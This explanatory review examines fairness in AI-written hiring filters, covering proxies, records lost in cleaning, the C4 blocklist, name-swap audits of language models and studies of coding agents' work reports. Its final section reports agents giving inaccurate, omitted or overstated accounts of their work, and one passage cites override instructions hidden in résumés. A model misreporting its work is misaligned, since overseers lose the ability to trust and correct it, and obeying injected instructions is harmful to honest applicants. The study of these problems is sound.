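A common precaution is to remove sex, race and age from a file before building a rule from it. Researchers call the idea behind this "fairness through unawareness", meaning that a decision is fair if the procedure doesn't use the sensitive attribute. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that people often credit it with avoiding direct discrimination. This requirement is easy to check and rules out a line such as `if sex == "F"`, and the clerk's script meets it.

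Leaving a protected field out of a filter does not prevent unequal effects, because other fields carry the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a name on a CV can reveal gender, as can many small clues combined in a person's browsing history. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) makes the same point about hiring and gives location as a possible proxy. The 15 km limit in line 9 raises this concern.

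*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) tested how much information about a sensitive attribute remains in the data after the attribute is deleted. The researchers trained a second model to predict the attribute from the remaining fields. It still predicted the attribute well, even on a version of the Adult income data that also lacked the fields most closely correlated with it. Deleting gender and race didn't make the original models' decisions fairer.

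Results elsewhere are more mixed. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) removed the protected attribute from models in four policy settings. Fairness improved somewhat in education crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, though disparities remained in both. Removal had no effect in housing safety, and in mental health care for prison inmates, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average. A trained model that knows which group someone belongs to can learn patterns specific to that group, which may be why removal sometimes does harm. The clerk's script applies fixed thresholds instead of learning from data, so deleting a `sex` column that it never reads would not change its results.

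An auditor, however, needs the column to compare the groups. *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* (2021) reports that some researchers therefore prefer to collect protected attributes and use them appropriately rather than delete them.

*Talking Trees* (2025) describes a language model that was instructed to be fair while building a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no tests, to predict income. The model's published reasoning identifies marital status as closely tied to gender and includes a plan to exclude both that field and one describing family relationships. The next steps in the plan were to raise the scores on branches where at least 60% of the people were women and to check the effect on fairness. This is one edited trace from a model explicitly told to be fair, so it doesn't show that an agent would look for proxies unprompted.

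The trace also shows a loophole in unawareness. The finished tree wouldn't use anyone's sex as an input, but the model would have used sex to decide which scores to raise. Someone could lower women's scores the same way and then delete the sex column, and the result would still count as unaware.

### What models do when the column is there

If the sensitive column is kept for audits, an agent may find it in the file. Bui and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act encourages organisations to collect such data for auditing and removing bias, so models will often encounter it. Their experiment tested what models do when that happens.

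The researchers gave ten models seven prediction tasks, on violent crime rates, reoffending, income, employee performance, insurance charges, creditworthiness and passing the bar exam. Each prompt let the model choose from two or three sensitive fields, up to 11 ordinary ones and three decoys, such as a favourite colour. The researchers wrote 50 versions of each task and shuffled the order of the fields. In one set of prompts they asked for if-statements, and in the other they asked for a machine-learning pipeline, which is a program that prepares data and trains a statistical model on it. Another language model then listed the fields that influenced each program's prediction, and it was correct on 98% of a sample that a researcher had labelled by hand.

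According to the paper's abstract, sensitive attributes appeared in 87.7% of pipelines and 59.2% of if-statements. The pipeline rate was high for every model, from 71.2% for Gemma 3 27B to 98.6% for CodeGemma 7B. The body of the paper gives overall rates of 88.3% and 58.7%, and in one place 83.3% for pipelines. The smaller differences are probably because only some of the figures include GPT-5 Mini. One passage gives 180 combinations of model and sensitive field, which fits nine models, and another gives 200, which fits ten.

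Effort may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of program. Each field in an if-statement needs its own condition, so a model has to choose a few, whereas adding a field to a pipeline takes one more name in a list. In one test on the crime data, Bui and colleagues varied the number of ordinary fields. When it rose from five to 90, the share of Llama 3.3 70B's if-statements that used sensitive attributes fell from 90% to 20%, while the share for pipelines fell only from 95% to 93%. Bui and colleagues instead suggest that models conceive of the two tasks differently, since the gap remained when the models only had to choose fields for the pipeline. That result also fits the effort explanation, because choosing fields still means writing a list of names.

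The models left out most of the decoys, so they weren't copying every field into the program. But the prompt told them to "make sure to only use useful attributes". Age and race may well help to predict reoffending, particularly in records shaped by past discrimination, so a model that followed this instruction without considering fairness would produce the same pattern. Researchers could test this explanation by including a sensitive field and telling the model that it doesn't help the prediction. If models still used the field, its usefulness couldn't be the reason.

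Bui and colleagues also showed the models finished programs and asked whether each used a sensitive attribute. On average, the models' accuracy on pipelines was within 1.2 percentage points of their accuracy on if-statements, although they wrote biased pipelines far more often than biased if-statements. So the ability to recognize sensitive attributes doesn't explain the difference in bias, and a model may be able to identify a sensitive field when asked and still include it when writing code.

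Instructions reduced the problem only when they were specific. The published results for nine models give these averages:

| Instruction | If-statements using a sensitive attribute | Pipelines using a sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 88% |
| Avoid biased code | 58% | 90% |
| Don't use sensitive attributes | 47% | 66% |
| Don't use sensitive attributes, and think step by step | 41% | 58% |

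In a separate test on four models, the prompt listed the forbidden fields, such as race, sex, age and city. The share of pipelines that used them fell from 89.1% to 4.2% for Llama and from 78.7% to 2.9% for Qwen2.5 72B. CodeGemma 7B, a much smaller model, still used them 76.2% of the time. An organisation could give an agent such a list, but it wouldn't include `longest_gap_months`. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test proxies, so their results can't show whether the models relied more on other fields once the listed ones were forbidden.

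The study measures a risk of discrimination, not actual harm. The researchers didn't train the models that the pipelines describe, and a trained model might give race almost no weight. But they checked 180 pipelines by hand, and every one used the sensitive fields as ordinary inputs, with no attempt to correct for bias.

### Records lost in cleaning

Line 4 of the clerk's script shows only one of the ways a script can lose people before selection starts. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) warns that such failures are dangerous because they look like normal completions.

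In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent, had scored zero. In 405 of them, or 70%, the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a problem. Those 405 runs made up 38% of all 1,054 tasks. The tasks were general data analysis, not decisions about people, and lost rows were only one of several causes of the wrong answers.

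Joining two tables is a frequent cause of dropped records. An inner join keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, such a join dropped a whole year of data without raising an error. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) lists inner joins that exclude valid rows among the mistakes agents make, and *Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) describes one that returns no rows and no warning because the country names in the two tables don't match. *DataSage* (2025) describes an agent that tried to join sales to marketing records when one table stored dates as text and the other as date objects. No rows matched, and the agent concluded that the marketing campaign had no impact.

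A partial loss of records is harder to notice than an empty table. If the clerk's employer stored typing scores in a separate file and the agent matched the two files by name, it would drop an applicant listed as Muñoz in one and Munoz in the other, but keep an applicant listed as Smith in both. In a case from *DAComp* (2025), an agent left out two of the data sources it needed and missed nearly a quarter of the records, analysing 9,073 instead of 11,838.

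Dates cause similar trouble. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) attributes 23.2% of the wrong answers from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash to errors in transforming data, and mentions date formats among the common mistakes. Two lines using pandas, a popular Python library for tables, are enough to turn a date format into a selection rule:

```
df["start"] = pd.to_datetime(df["start"], format="%m/%d/%Y", errors="coerce")
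df = df.dropna()
```

The first line reads dates in the American order, month before day, and replaces any date it can't read with a blank. The second deletes every row that contains a blank. An applicant who writes 25 March 2015 as 25/03/2015 is removed, because there is no 25th month. About 60% of the days in a year fall after the 12th of the month, so roughly that share of day-first dates would get the applicant's row deleted. The script would misread most of the others, taking 4 March for 3 April, for example. Nearly all the applicants removed this way would be people who learned to write dates outside the United States.

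`dropna()` also deletes rows with blanks in columns that the filter never uses, and the losses accumulate across columns. If each of ten columns is blank for 3% of one group, independently of the other columns, the group keeps 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of its rows. A group with 6% blanks in each column keeps 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54%. The impact ratio is therefore 0.73 before the script compares any qualifications.

Missing values tend to be more common in some groups, as in the Adult income data. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, suggest that people may withhold information that others could use against them, and that organisations may collect less complete data on minorities. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, examined five datasets and also found more missing values in historically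 disadvantaged groups. They found too little evidence to say the same of other errors, such as extreme values or wrong labels, so dirty data in general isn't a reliable sign of group membership.

Filling in missing values keeps people in the file, but it can also affect groups unequally. Guha and colleagues evaluated more than 26,000 models and found that automated cleaning was more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it. Filling in missing values tended to make results less fair between groups defined by a single attribute, such as sex, but fairer between groups defined by two, such as black women and white men. These findings concern models trained on the cleaned data, where deleting a row slightly changes what the model learns. Deleting a row in a filter excludes an applicant.

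If an agent trains its filter on past decisions, deleting incomplete rows may also remove some of the more useful data. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that outcomes usually differed less between groups in the incomplete rows than in the complete ones. They add that common fairness toolkits either removed incomplete data or expected users to have done so. An auditor who relied on such a toolkit could repeat the script's mistake.

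Truncating a list can also introduce bias. An agent may test its code on the first 200 rows and leave the limit in, or read only the first page of results from a database. If the records are sorted by surname, the script then excludes everyone late in the alphabet, which can affect some ethnic groups more than others because surnames differ between groups.

Automatic checks can catch some of these errors. Yan and colleagues built a system, RADAR, that records what an agent has found in its files and compares each new step with that record. If an agent filters for "United States" in a column whose only values are "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the step and returns the values. RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. None of the checks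 that Yan and colleagues describe would clearly stop line 4 of the clerk's script, which is valid code and leaves most of the rows in place. Printing ten of the removed names would probably be enough for the personnel officer to see the fault.

### The C4 blocklist

People wrote a filter with this kind of effect before agents did. C4 is a collection of English web pages from a 2019 crawl, used to train language models. To keep out offensive material, its creators deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. This removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

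Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the collection with and without this step. They couldn't identify the writers and thought it ethically questionable to try, so they estimated each page's dialect using a model trained on census data about race and 60 million tweets with known locations.

| Most likely dialect of the page | Removed | Kept | Ratio to white-aligned English |
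|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 58% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 68% | 0.72 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 93.8% | 1.00 |
| Other | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.99 |

The list would show adverse impact on both minority dialects under the four-fifths guideline, although that guideline applies to jobs, not web pages. Much of what the list removed was also harmless. When Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample the researchers read, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, while the rest were offensive, sexual or both.

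The dialect figures may overstate the effect. The list includes a slur that some black speakers have reclaimed, and the dialect model may treat that word as a sign of African American English and so assign more of the deleted pages to that dialect. Misclassification is unlikely to explain the whole gap between removal rates of 42% and 6.2%, though. The list can't be the main reason why only 0.07% of the finished collection is in African American English, because the removal rates imply that the share was only about 0.11% before the list was applied.

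A banned-word list takes only a few lines of code, so an agent cleaning up a website's comments could easily write one. Dodge and colleagues could measure the damage from C4's list only because they had a version of the dataset that still contained the deleted pages. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a later study of African American language in training data, applied the same list to separate the pages it removes from those it leaves.

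### When a correlated criterion is job-related

Groups meet many legitimate criteria at different rates. A strength test for a job lifting heavy boxes will reject more women than men, but without it an employer could hire people who can't do the work. A rule that excluded every field correlated with sex, race or age might leave an employer with almost nothing to select on. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* found that models predicted less accurately without the sensitive fields and those closely correlated with them, and suggests that this information may be "necessary" for a correct prediction.

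A field can improve a model's accuracy without being necessary, though, because accuracy depends on what the model predicts. If managers at the clerk's company had been less likely to promote people who took parental leave, an employment gap would help predict promotion even if it had no effect on anyone's work. Removing this field would then make the model less accurate at predicting the managers' decisions, but not at predicting how well people work.

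A better test, which the law applies in various forms, has two parts. First, the employer has to show that the job requires what the criterion measures. If it does, the second part is whether another criterion would serve the employer about as well with a less unequal effect.

Line 4 fails because no clerk's job requires a name without an accent or a hyphen. Line 7 fails because the officer can ask for the qualification itself, whatever its date. Line 9 may be meant to select people who can get to the office on time, but the company could ask applicants whether they can be there by nine.

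Line 8 is the closest case. Recent practice may matter for a clerk, and the employers in *Hidden Workers* who filtered on gaps believed that it did. But line 8 also counts old gaps, so it is a poor measure of recent practice. The company could instead reject people who have been out of office work for the past two years. If that excluded 60 of the 400 women and 60 of the 600 men, 85% of the women and 90% of the men would pass, and the rule's impact ratio would be 0.94 instead of 0.59. A short test of typing and filing would measure the skill even more directly, though the company would also have to justify the pass mark, since a clerk may need to type 40 words a minute but probably not 90.

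An employer who chose a criterion deliberately can explain its purpose. The agent chose the criterion on line 8, so the officer could only justify it afterwards. Alternatives are now easier to find, since an agent can write ten versions of the script in a few minutes and an auditor can compare their selection rates the same afternoon. Finding out whether the people each version selects would make good clerks takes much longer, because `applicants.csv` doesn't record how well anyone did the job.

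## Whether a generated filter is fairer than the model judging each case

Instead of using a script, the company could have the same model read all 1,000 applications, one at a time. Line 8 of the script rejects an applicant for a nine-month gap whatever the reason, while a model that reads her covering letter can take into account that she was looking after a baby. The model might still judge applicants unfairly, which researchers have tested mostly by changing the name on an application.

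### Fourteen models and a changed name

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers showed each of 14 models one candidate at a time and asked for a yes or no on offering a phone interview. A second comparison, of male and female names, used 48,048 pairs and 13 models. The table shows results for seven of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured candidates with white or male names, and the share of yes answers comes from the race comparison.

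| Model and release | Answered yes | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
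| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, or seven under a stricter threshold that corrects for testing many models. In the second comparison, ten of the 12 later models favoured women and the other two showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to correct prejudice first overshot and then moved towards neutrality. The results fit that explanation but don't test it, and the reversal is measured against a single model from 2023.

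The gaps are small in percentage points, but the same gap matters more when fewer applicants are accepted. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92% of the white names and 90% of the Black names, an impact ratio of 0.98. If a filter kept only 12% of applicants, as the clerk's script does, a two-point gap would mean 13% against 11%, a ratio of 0.85. Claude 3 Haiku accepted about 28% of the women and 22% of the men, a ratio just below the four-fifths guideline.

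The audit also doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave different answers within 2,803 pairs, or 12% of them. The white name got the yes in 1,382 of these and the Black name in 1,421. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) call this kind of result "symmetric instability", in which a name affects how a model treats someone but no group consistently gains. Alternatively, the model's answer might have varied even if the name had stayed the same. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, assumed that this made every answer repeatable, and sent each application once, so their data can't separate the two explanations. Random variation shouldn't shift the average gap, because it affects both names alike.

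Nghiem and colleagues had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés, running every version twice under the same name for comparison. They found that changing the name altered the wording slightly more than repeating the run did.

### Six groups and two runs

It is right to compare a gap with the model's ordinary variation, but easy to do it incorrectly. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) did so in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*, then proved how large the error was. Their benchmark gives an invented profile six names in turn, for white, Black and Hispanic men and women. A model decides on each version separately and, in the hiring task, also gives it a score out of 100.

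Suppose a model scores one applicant for the clerk's job repeatedly, and that its scores vary at random with a standard deviation of four points. Two runs will differ by 1.128 × 4 ≈ 4.5 points on average, if the variation follows the usual bell curve. Now suppose the model scores the six named versions and pays no attention to the names. These are in effect six more runs of the same application. The highest and lowest of six will be further apart than any two runs taken at random, simply because there are more chances of an unusually high or low score:

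```
average gap between 2 runs:               1.128 × 4 ≈  4.5 points
average gap, highest to lowest of 6 runs: 2.534 × 4 ≈ 10.1 points
ratio:                                    2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25
```

The four points cancel out, so the ratio is the same for a steady model and an erratic one. An auditor who divides the spread across six groups by the difference between two runs will get about 2.25 even when there is no disparity. The earlier draft reported a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity.

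Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model accepts a weak applicant 10% of the time at random, two runs disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. Six runs are not unanimous in 1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶ ≈ 47% of cases, 2.6 times as often.

The remedy is to compare the spread across six results with the spread that six runs would produce by chance. Morla and colleagues estimated the chance spread by sending identical applications to the model two or three times and measuring how much the answers varied. The old comparison had put 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt above the noise. The corrected comparison put 10 above it, and in those 10 the model's repeated answers were so nearly identical that the ratio of spread to noise means little.

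A small shift that always goes the same way may still not show up in the spread, so Morla and colleagues added a second test comparing each group's average score across all the profiles. They shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled averages were as far apart as the real ones. If the names don't affect the scores, the differences between the real averages should be typical of those produced by shuffling.

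The study covers 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage by three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B. After a correction for multiple testing, the second test found a difference in four of the 34 combinations in the main analysis, all in hiring. White men's names had the lowest average in each of the four. The highest and lowest groups were only 1.44 to 2.67 points apart, and the group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation between repeated calls. Black men had the lowest average in the combination with the study's largest gap, 4.54 points, which narrowly missed significance. One of the four combinations also fell below the four-fifths threshold, since 50% of the versions with white men's names were accepted and 65% of those with Black women's names, but it used only 24 profiles.

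Morla and colleagues say they offer "an instrument and a correction, not a general finding". Their restraint is justified, because three of the models share a developer and each group had only five names. The number of surviving combinations also depends on a choice they made after seeing the results. Their original plan would have left six, and a stricter correction would have left three. They think the low scores for white men are the result a new study is most likely to overturn.

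Each condition in the benchmark is a single call to the model with an extra instruction, although the subtitle is about whether agents discriminate when they act. In the "panel" condition, the model plays both an advocate and a sceptic within one reply. In another, it may ask for more information but receives none. No model writes or runs a program, or takes any other action, so the study is evidence about direct judgement and not about generated filters.

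### Why these figures can't be set beside the code studies

A gap of two points measures something different from the share of a model's functions that used a sensitive attribute, which was more than half in some studies. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that models are much fairer when they judge each case themselves.

In the hiring audits, a model has to infer race or sex from a name, while in the code studies it usually gets the attribute as a labelled field. It could easily ignore the name and use the field. A name test can also be misleading. The clerk's script would pass one despite its unequal effect on women, because it gives the same result when an auditor replaces one name in plain English letters with another.

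Both hiring audits also give the paired candidates identical work histories, which removes the differences that line 8 acts on. They would therefore miss the same bias in a model that marked people down for career breaks. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) has a more suitable design. It gives 18 models anonymised résumés with subtle social and cultural markers, and compares each résumé with a neutral version with the same qualifications.

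Bias scores for code and audits of direct judgement also use different units. A bias score for code counts programs, so a function that gives men one extra point counts as much as one that rejects every woman. An audit of direct judgement counts people or points. A two-point shift in an applicant's score affects only those close to the cut-off, while line 7 rejects everyone who graduated before 2012.

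A script's weights can also be read directly in its code, such as the half point per month in the scoring example. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) had to estimate how much weight a model gave each factor from its scores, using a method that economists use on human recruiters. The model put very little weight on sex and ethnicity overall, but its scores still varied with both.

Finally, the clerk's script makes the same decisions each time it runs on the same cases, though they can change if the agent writes the script again. A model judging each case may vary between identical requests, even at temperature zero. When Morla and colleagues sent one open model three identical requests at that setting, it returned two different decisions.

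That variation affects whole groups of applicants at once. Suppose that a model judging directly would reject each of the 290 applicants with a long employment gap half the time, independently of the others, and that half of all newly written scripts would contain line 8. An applicant with a gap has, on average, a 50% chance of rejection under either method, but direct judgement rejects about 145 of them in every run, while a script rejects all 290 or none. If no other rule is considered, direct judgement keeps about 75% of the women and 92.5% of the men in each run, an impact ratio of about 0.81. Each script has a ratio of either 0.59 or 1. An auditor who pooled the results of many scripts would also get about 0.81, just above the four-fifths guideline, even though half the scripts were well below it.

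### Programs and models under the same test

The closest published comparison concerns chatbot answers rather than applicants. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs that score the quality of an answer, then combined eight of them by vote to pick the better of two answers. They tested the programs and nine small language models on pairs of equally good answers, changed something irrelevant, and counted how often the verdict flipped.

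Swapping the order of the answers never changed the programs' verdicts, but it changed the models' verdicts in 40% to 94% of cases. A program that scores each answer separately can't be influenced by their order. Rewriting one answer from a male-only perspective changed the programs' verdicts in 7.7% of cases, a higher rate than for eight of the nine models. The programs measure features like word overlap and sentence length, so the changes in wording probably affected the verdicts rather than gender itself, but an applicant who lost an interview that way would be no better off.

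The programs had the advantage of being editable. Huang, Qiu and Sala asked a coding agent to remove the biases, and the flips on gendered wording fell to 3.7%. The agent's removal of bonuses for lists and headings worked less well. Decorative formatting then changed fewer verdicts, but the decorated answer won in 53% of cases, up from 49%.

These results can't show whether a model is fairer when it writes a program or when it judges each case, because the model that wrote the programs wasn't one of the judges. It was also probably much more capable than the judges, since the largest judge had 14 billion parameters.

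*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) comes closer to decisions about people because it studies credit applicants. A model that judged applicants directly labelled 81% of them "at risk" in a test set where only half were. Written thresholds developed with a model's help didn't favour either label. This shows that the model was biased towards one answer, but the published comparison doesn't break down the results by applicants' sex or race.

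Another weakness of direct judgement is that applicants can write instructions to the model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that the risk from override requests hidden in a résumé was about 96%, and fell below 6% when the prompt clearly separated the employer's rules from the applicant's text. Lines 7 to 9 of the clerk's script compare three numbers, so a sentence in a covering letter can't affect them. This protects honest applicants from those who would hide instructions, but the script also ignores the letter that explains the nine-month gap.

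### An experiment on the clerk's applicants

To find out which is fairer, a researcher would give one model the same request and the same 1,000 applicants under two procedures. In the first, the model would read and score each application. In the second, it would work as an agent, writing a filter and running it. The researcher would keep the applicants' sex, race and age in a separate file for the audit. Each procedure would run many times, and in the second the agent would write a new script from scratch each time.

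*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) provides a template for this comparison. It used 600 constructed applications to compare a single call to a model with a dialogue between two agents, one for the employer and one for the candidate. Gao and Jiang checked how many applications each procedure passed, whether both passed the same ones, and whether those passed again on a rerun. Even after they adjusted the cut-off so that GPT-5.5 passed similar numbers either way, the single call consistently passed 43 borderline applications and the dialogue 36, with only 24 in common. They did no demographic analysis and call their data unsuitable for claims about fairness.

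This comparison would also need to match the number of people selected, because impact ratios tend to look worse when a filter keeps fewer people. If one script kept 120 applicants and another kept 300, the researcher could compare the first with the model's 120 highest-scoring applicants and the second with its 300 highest. She would then calculate each group's selection rate, and test both the scripts and the model by changing names, graduation years and employment gaps one at a time.

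Her sample for the second procedure would be the scripts, not the applicants. If half of 50 scripts contained a gap rule, she would know the true share only to within about 14 percentage points, and adding 10,000 applicants wouldn't narrow that margin. She would also have to report how far the scripts' impact ratios varied, since an average of 0.81 would not show that some were at 0.59.

A third procedure, in which the model writes its criteria in ordinary language and then judges each application by them, would help explain any difference. If this produced the same gaps as the scripts, the cause would be the choice of one rule for everybody, and the programming would matter little.

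There is no known study of this kind. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Morla and colleagues put the cost of 1,080 decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5 at about $2.20, so having it judge all the clerk's applicants ten times would cost roughly $20 if the applications were as short as the profiles in their study.

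## Whether the agent's account of the filter matches what the filter does

A personnel officer who can't read Python can still read the agent's work report. In its report on the clerk's job, the agent wrote that it "filtered on qualifications, recent experience and availability". If that description were accurate and complete, it would matter much less that nobody at the company opens the script.

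### Four gaps in one work report

A report can differ from the program it describes in at least four ways, and this short report contains all of them.

The agent's description of the filter as testing "qualifications" is false, because line 7 tests only the year of graduation. An officer who believed the agent's report would expect a well-qualified applicant of 50 to have had a fair chance.

The report omits the criterion in line 4, which removes O'Neill and Muñoz. A report can leave out a rule like this and still contain only true statements.

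"Availability" is too vague. The word refers to line 9, and distance may be related to availability, but nobody could infer a 15 km limit from the word. The officer might take it to mean notice periods or working hours and see no reason to object.

The agent named the variable in line 8 "recent experience", so it was presumably trying to select people who had worked recently. Its report describes that intention, but the line also rejects people for gaps that ended years ago.

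The boundaries between these kinds of gaps aren't sharp. `qualified` is also a variable name, so "qualifications" could be left over from an intention the agent failed to carry out. The distinctions are still useful because the gaps need different corrections. If an officer wants recent experience, the code should be changed, whereas "availability" only needs a number added so the officer can decide whether to accept it.

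The agent may have written the misleading report without intending to deceive the officer. The three phrases match the three variable names, and line 4 has only a comment that calls the rows malformed. A colleague who summarised the script from its variable names could write the same sentence in good faith. Deception would require the agent to register in some way that the report was misleading and to write it for that reason. An investigator who suspected this would need further evidence, such as a passage in the session's log where the agent notices the problem with names and decides not to report it.

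### What studies of work reports have found

The most direct estimate of false statements comes from software development. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions developers recorded while working with coding agents. They took one report from each session that had one, set aside 32 that weren't clearly about work, and compared the other 435 with the sessions' logs. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or it went beyond what the log supported. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57 of those.

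Yang and colleagues categorized a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, for example by announcing that a fix worked when the log didn't establish it. The share among all wrong or unsupported claims may be lower, because a developer who runs the program soon notices a failed fix and can challenge the claim. Both sets consist of claims, so they mostly miss omissions. If the clerk's agent had written "I filtered on graduation year" without mentioning line 4, the report would probably have counted as faithful.

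In one of the 339 claims, an agent reported that a function it had written removed certain saved sessions before displaying a list. The function's tests passed, but in one situation it returned before finding out which sessions to exclude, so it removed none. As with "recent experience", the agent's report described the intended behaviour.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured omission and vagueness with a test called CTXGAP. An agent worked on 37 real software problems in four stages: investigation, repair, testing and an assessment of the remaining risk. A language model wrote questions about facts in the full record of each session, such as which attempts had failed, and 4,799 questions survived screening. The model was then called again to answer each question. It recovered 52.0% of the facts when given the agent's reports and the user's instructions,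 73.6% when given everything that had appeared on the screen, and 92.7% when given the full record.

Two people examined a sample of 195 lost facts. By their estimates, 55.4% and 59.2% of the loss came from facts the reports mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. Facts the reports didn't mention accounted for 42.1% and 33.7%. In one case, the report mentioned a test that used a fake database program, but not the two scripts the agent had written for it or what each did. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of a lost fact to a report, recovery didn't improve. Adding supporting detail raised it by 19 points more than the bare mention did, though they could see the correct answers when they chose the detail.

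This result counts against checking a work report by making sure that every rule has some counterpart in it. Line 9 would pass this check because the report contains the word "availability".

CTXGAP may exaggerate the practical loss, since a supervisor doesn't need every file name. But among 125 sampled questions that two models rated as relevant to supervision, the gap between the reports and the full record was 36 points. The main results also depend on one model, which wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading. A second version of the test, built on a different model, found a gap of 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7.

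*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how agents report plans they did not carry out. It analysed the SWE-chat collection of 5,851 sessions. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven, though most of the omitted actions were trivial. The more important result comes from the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report. When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to resemble the log. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

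Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that their result doesn't show intent. Their measure is also coarse. It sorts everything into six types of action, such as reading and writing, so it couldn't detect that line 8 counts old gaps. Still, their result makes "recent experience" look less like an isolated error.

Other evidence suggests that gross misreporting is uncommon. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran 14 combinations of model and harness on six small programming tasks, three times each, and recorded what they changed on disk. One check looked for runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, never mentioned a destructive command it had run, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never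 did.

The agents differed much more in whether they stayed silent about a conflict. When a user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted, Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction every time, and Claude Code never did. These results are rough, with only six replies for each combination, but they suggest that an agent can avoid gross misreports and still leave out something the user needs to know.

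The lowest published rate comes from pull requests. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 of them by five agents and found high inconsistency between description and code in 406, or 1.7%. They scored each one with a formula:

```
score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type
```

The scope term measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. Of the other two terms, one measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions were changed, and the other measures whether its wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as high inconsistency. Of 432 descriptions that people judged partly or wholly misaligned, 45.4% described changes that weren't in the code, and 22.0% understated the scope by leaving out significant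 changes.

### Why the rates differ so much

These results range from under 2% to over 90% partly because the researchers counted different things. The last column of the table shows how each measure applies to the clerk's work report.

| Study | What it counts | What counts as a failure | Failure rate | The clerk's work report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37% | Fails because of "qualifications" |
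| Xu and colleagues | Questions about facts | The reports don't contain the answer | 48% | Fails any question about an exact rule |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions | No claim refers to the action | 91% | Refers to the filtering, but not to inspecting the file or fixing errors |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull requests | A score below 0.61 | 1.7% | Probably passes |

The failure rate is much higher for reports than for claims, because a report with six claims fails if one of them is wrong. Other figures in the paper by Yang and colleagues imply that only about a fifth of the claims they checked were unfaithful.

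The definition and threshold matter at least as much. For the 1.7% figure, Gong and colleagues counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned, which would probably include a description that covered three of a filter's four rules. Their formula also doesn't account for what the code does. If the clerk's agent had submitted its script as a pull request, a short description would have suited the short program and been worded appropriately for a new feature.

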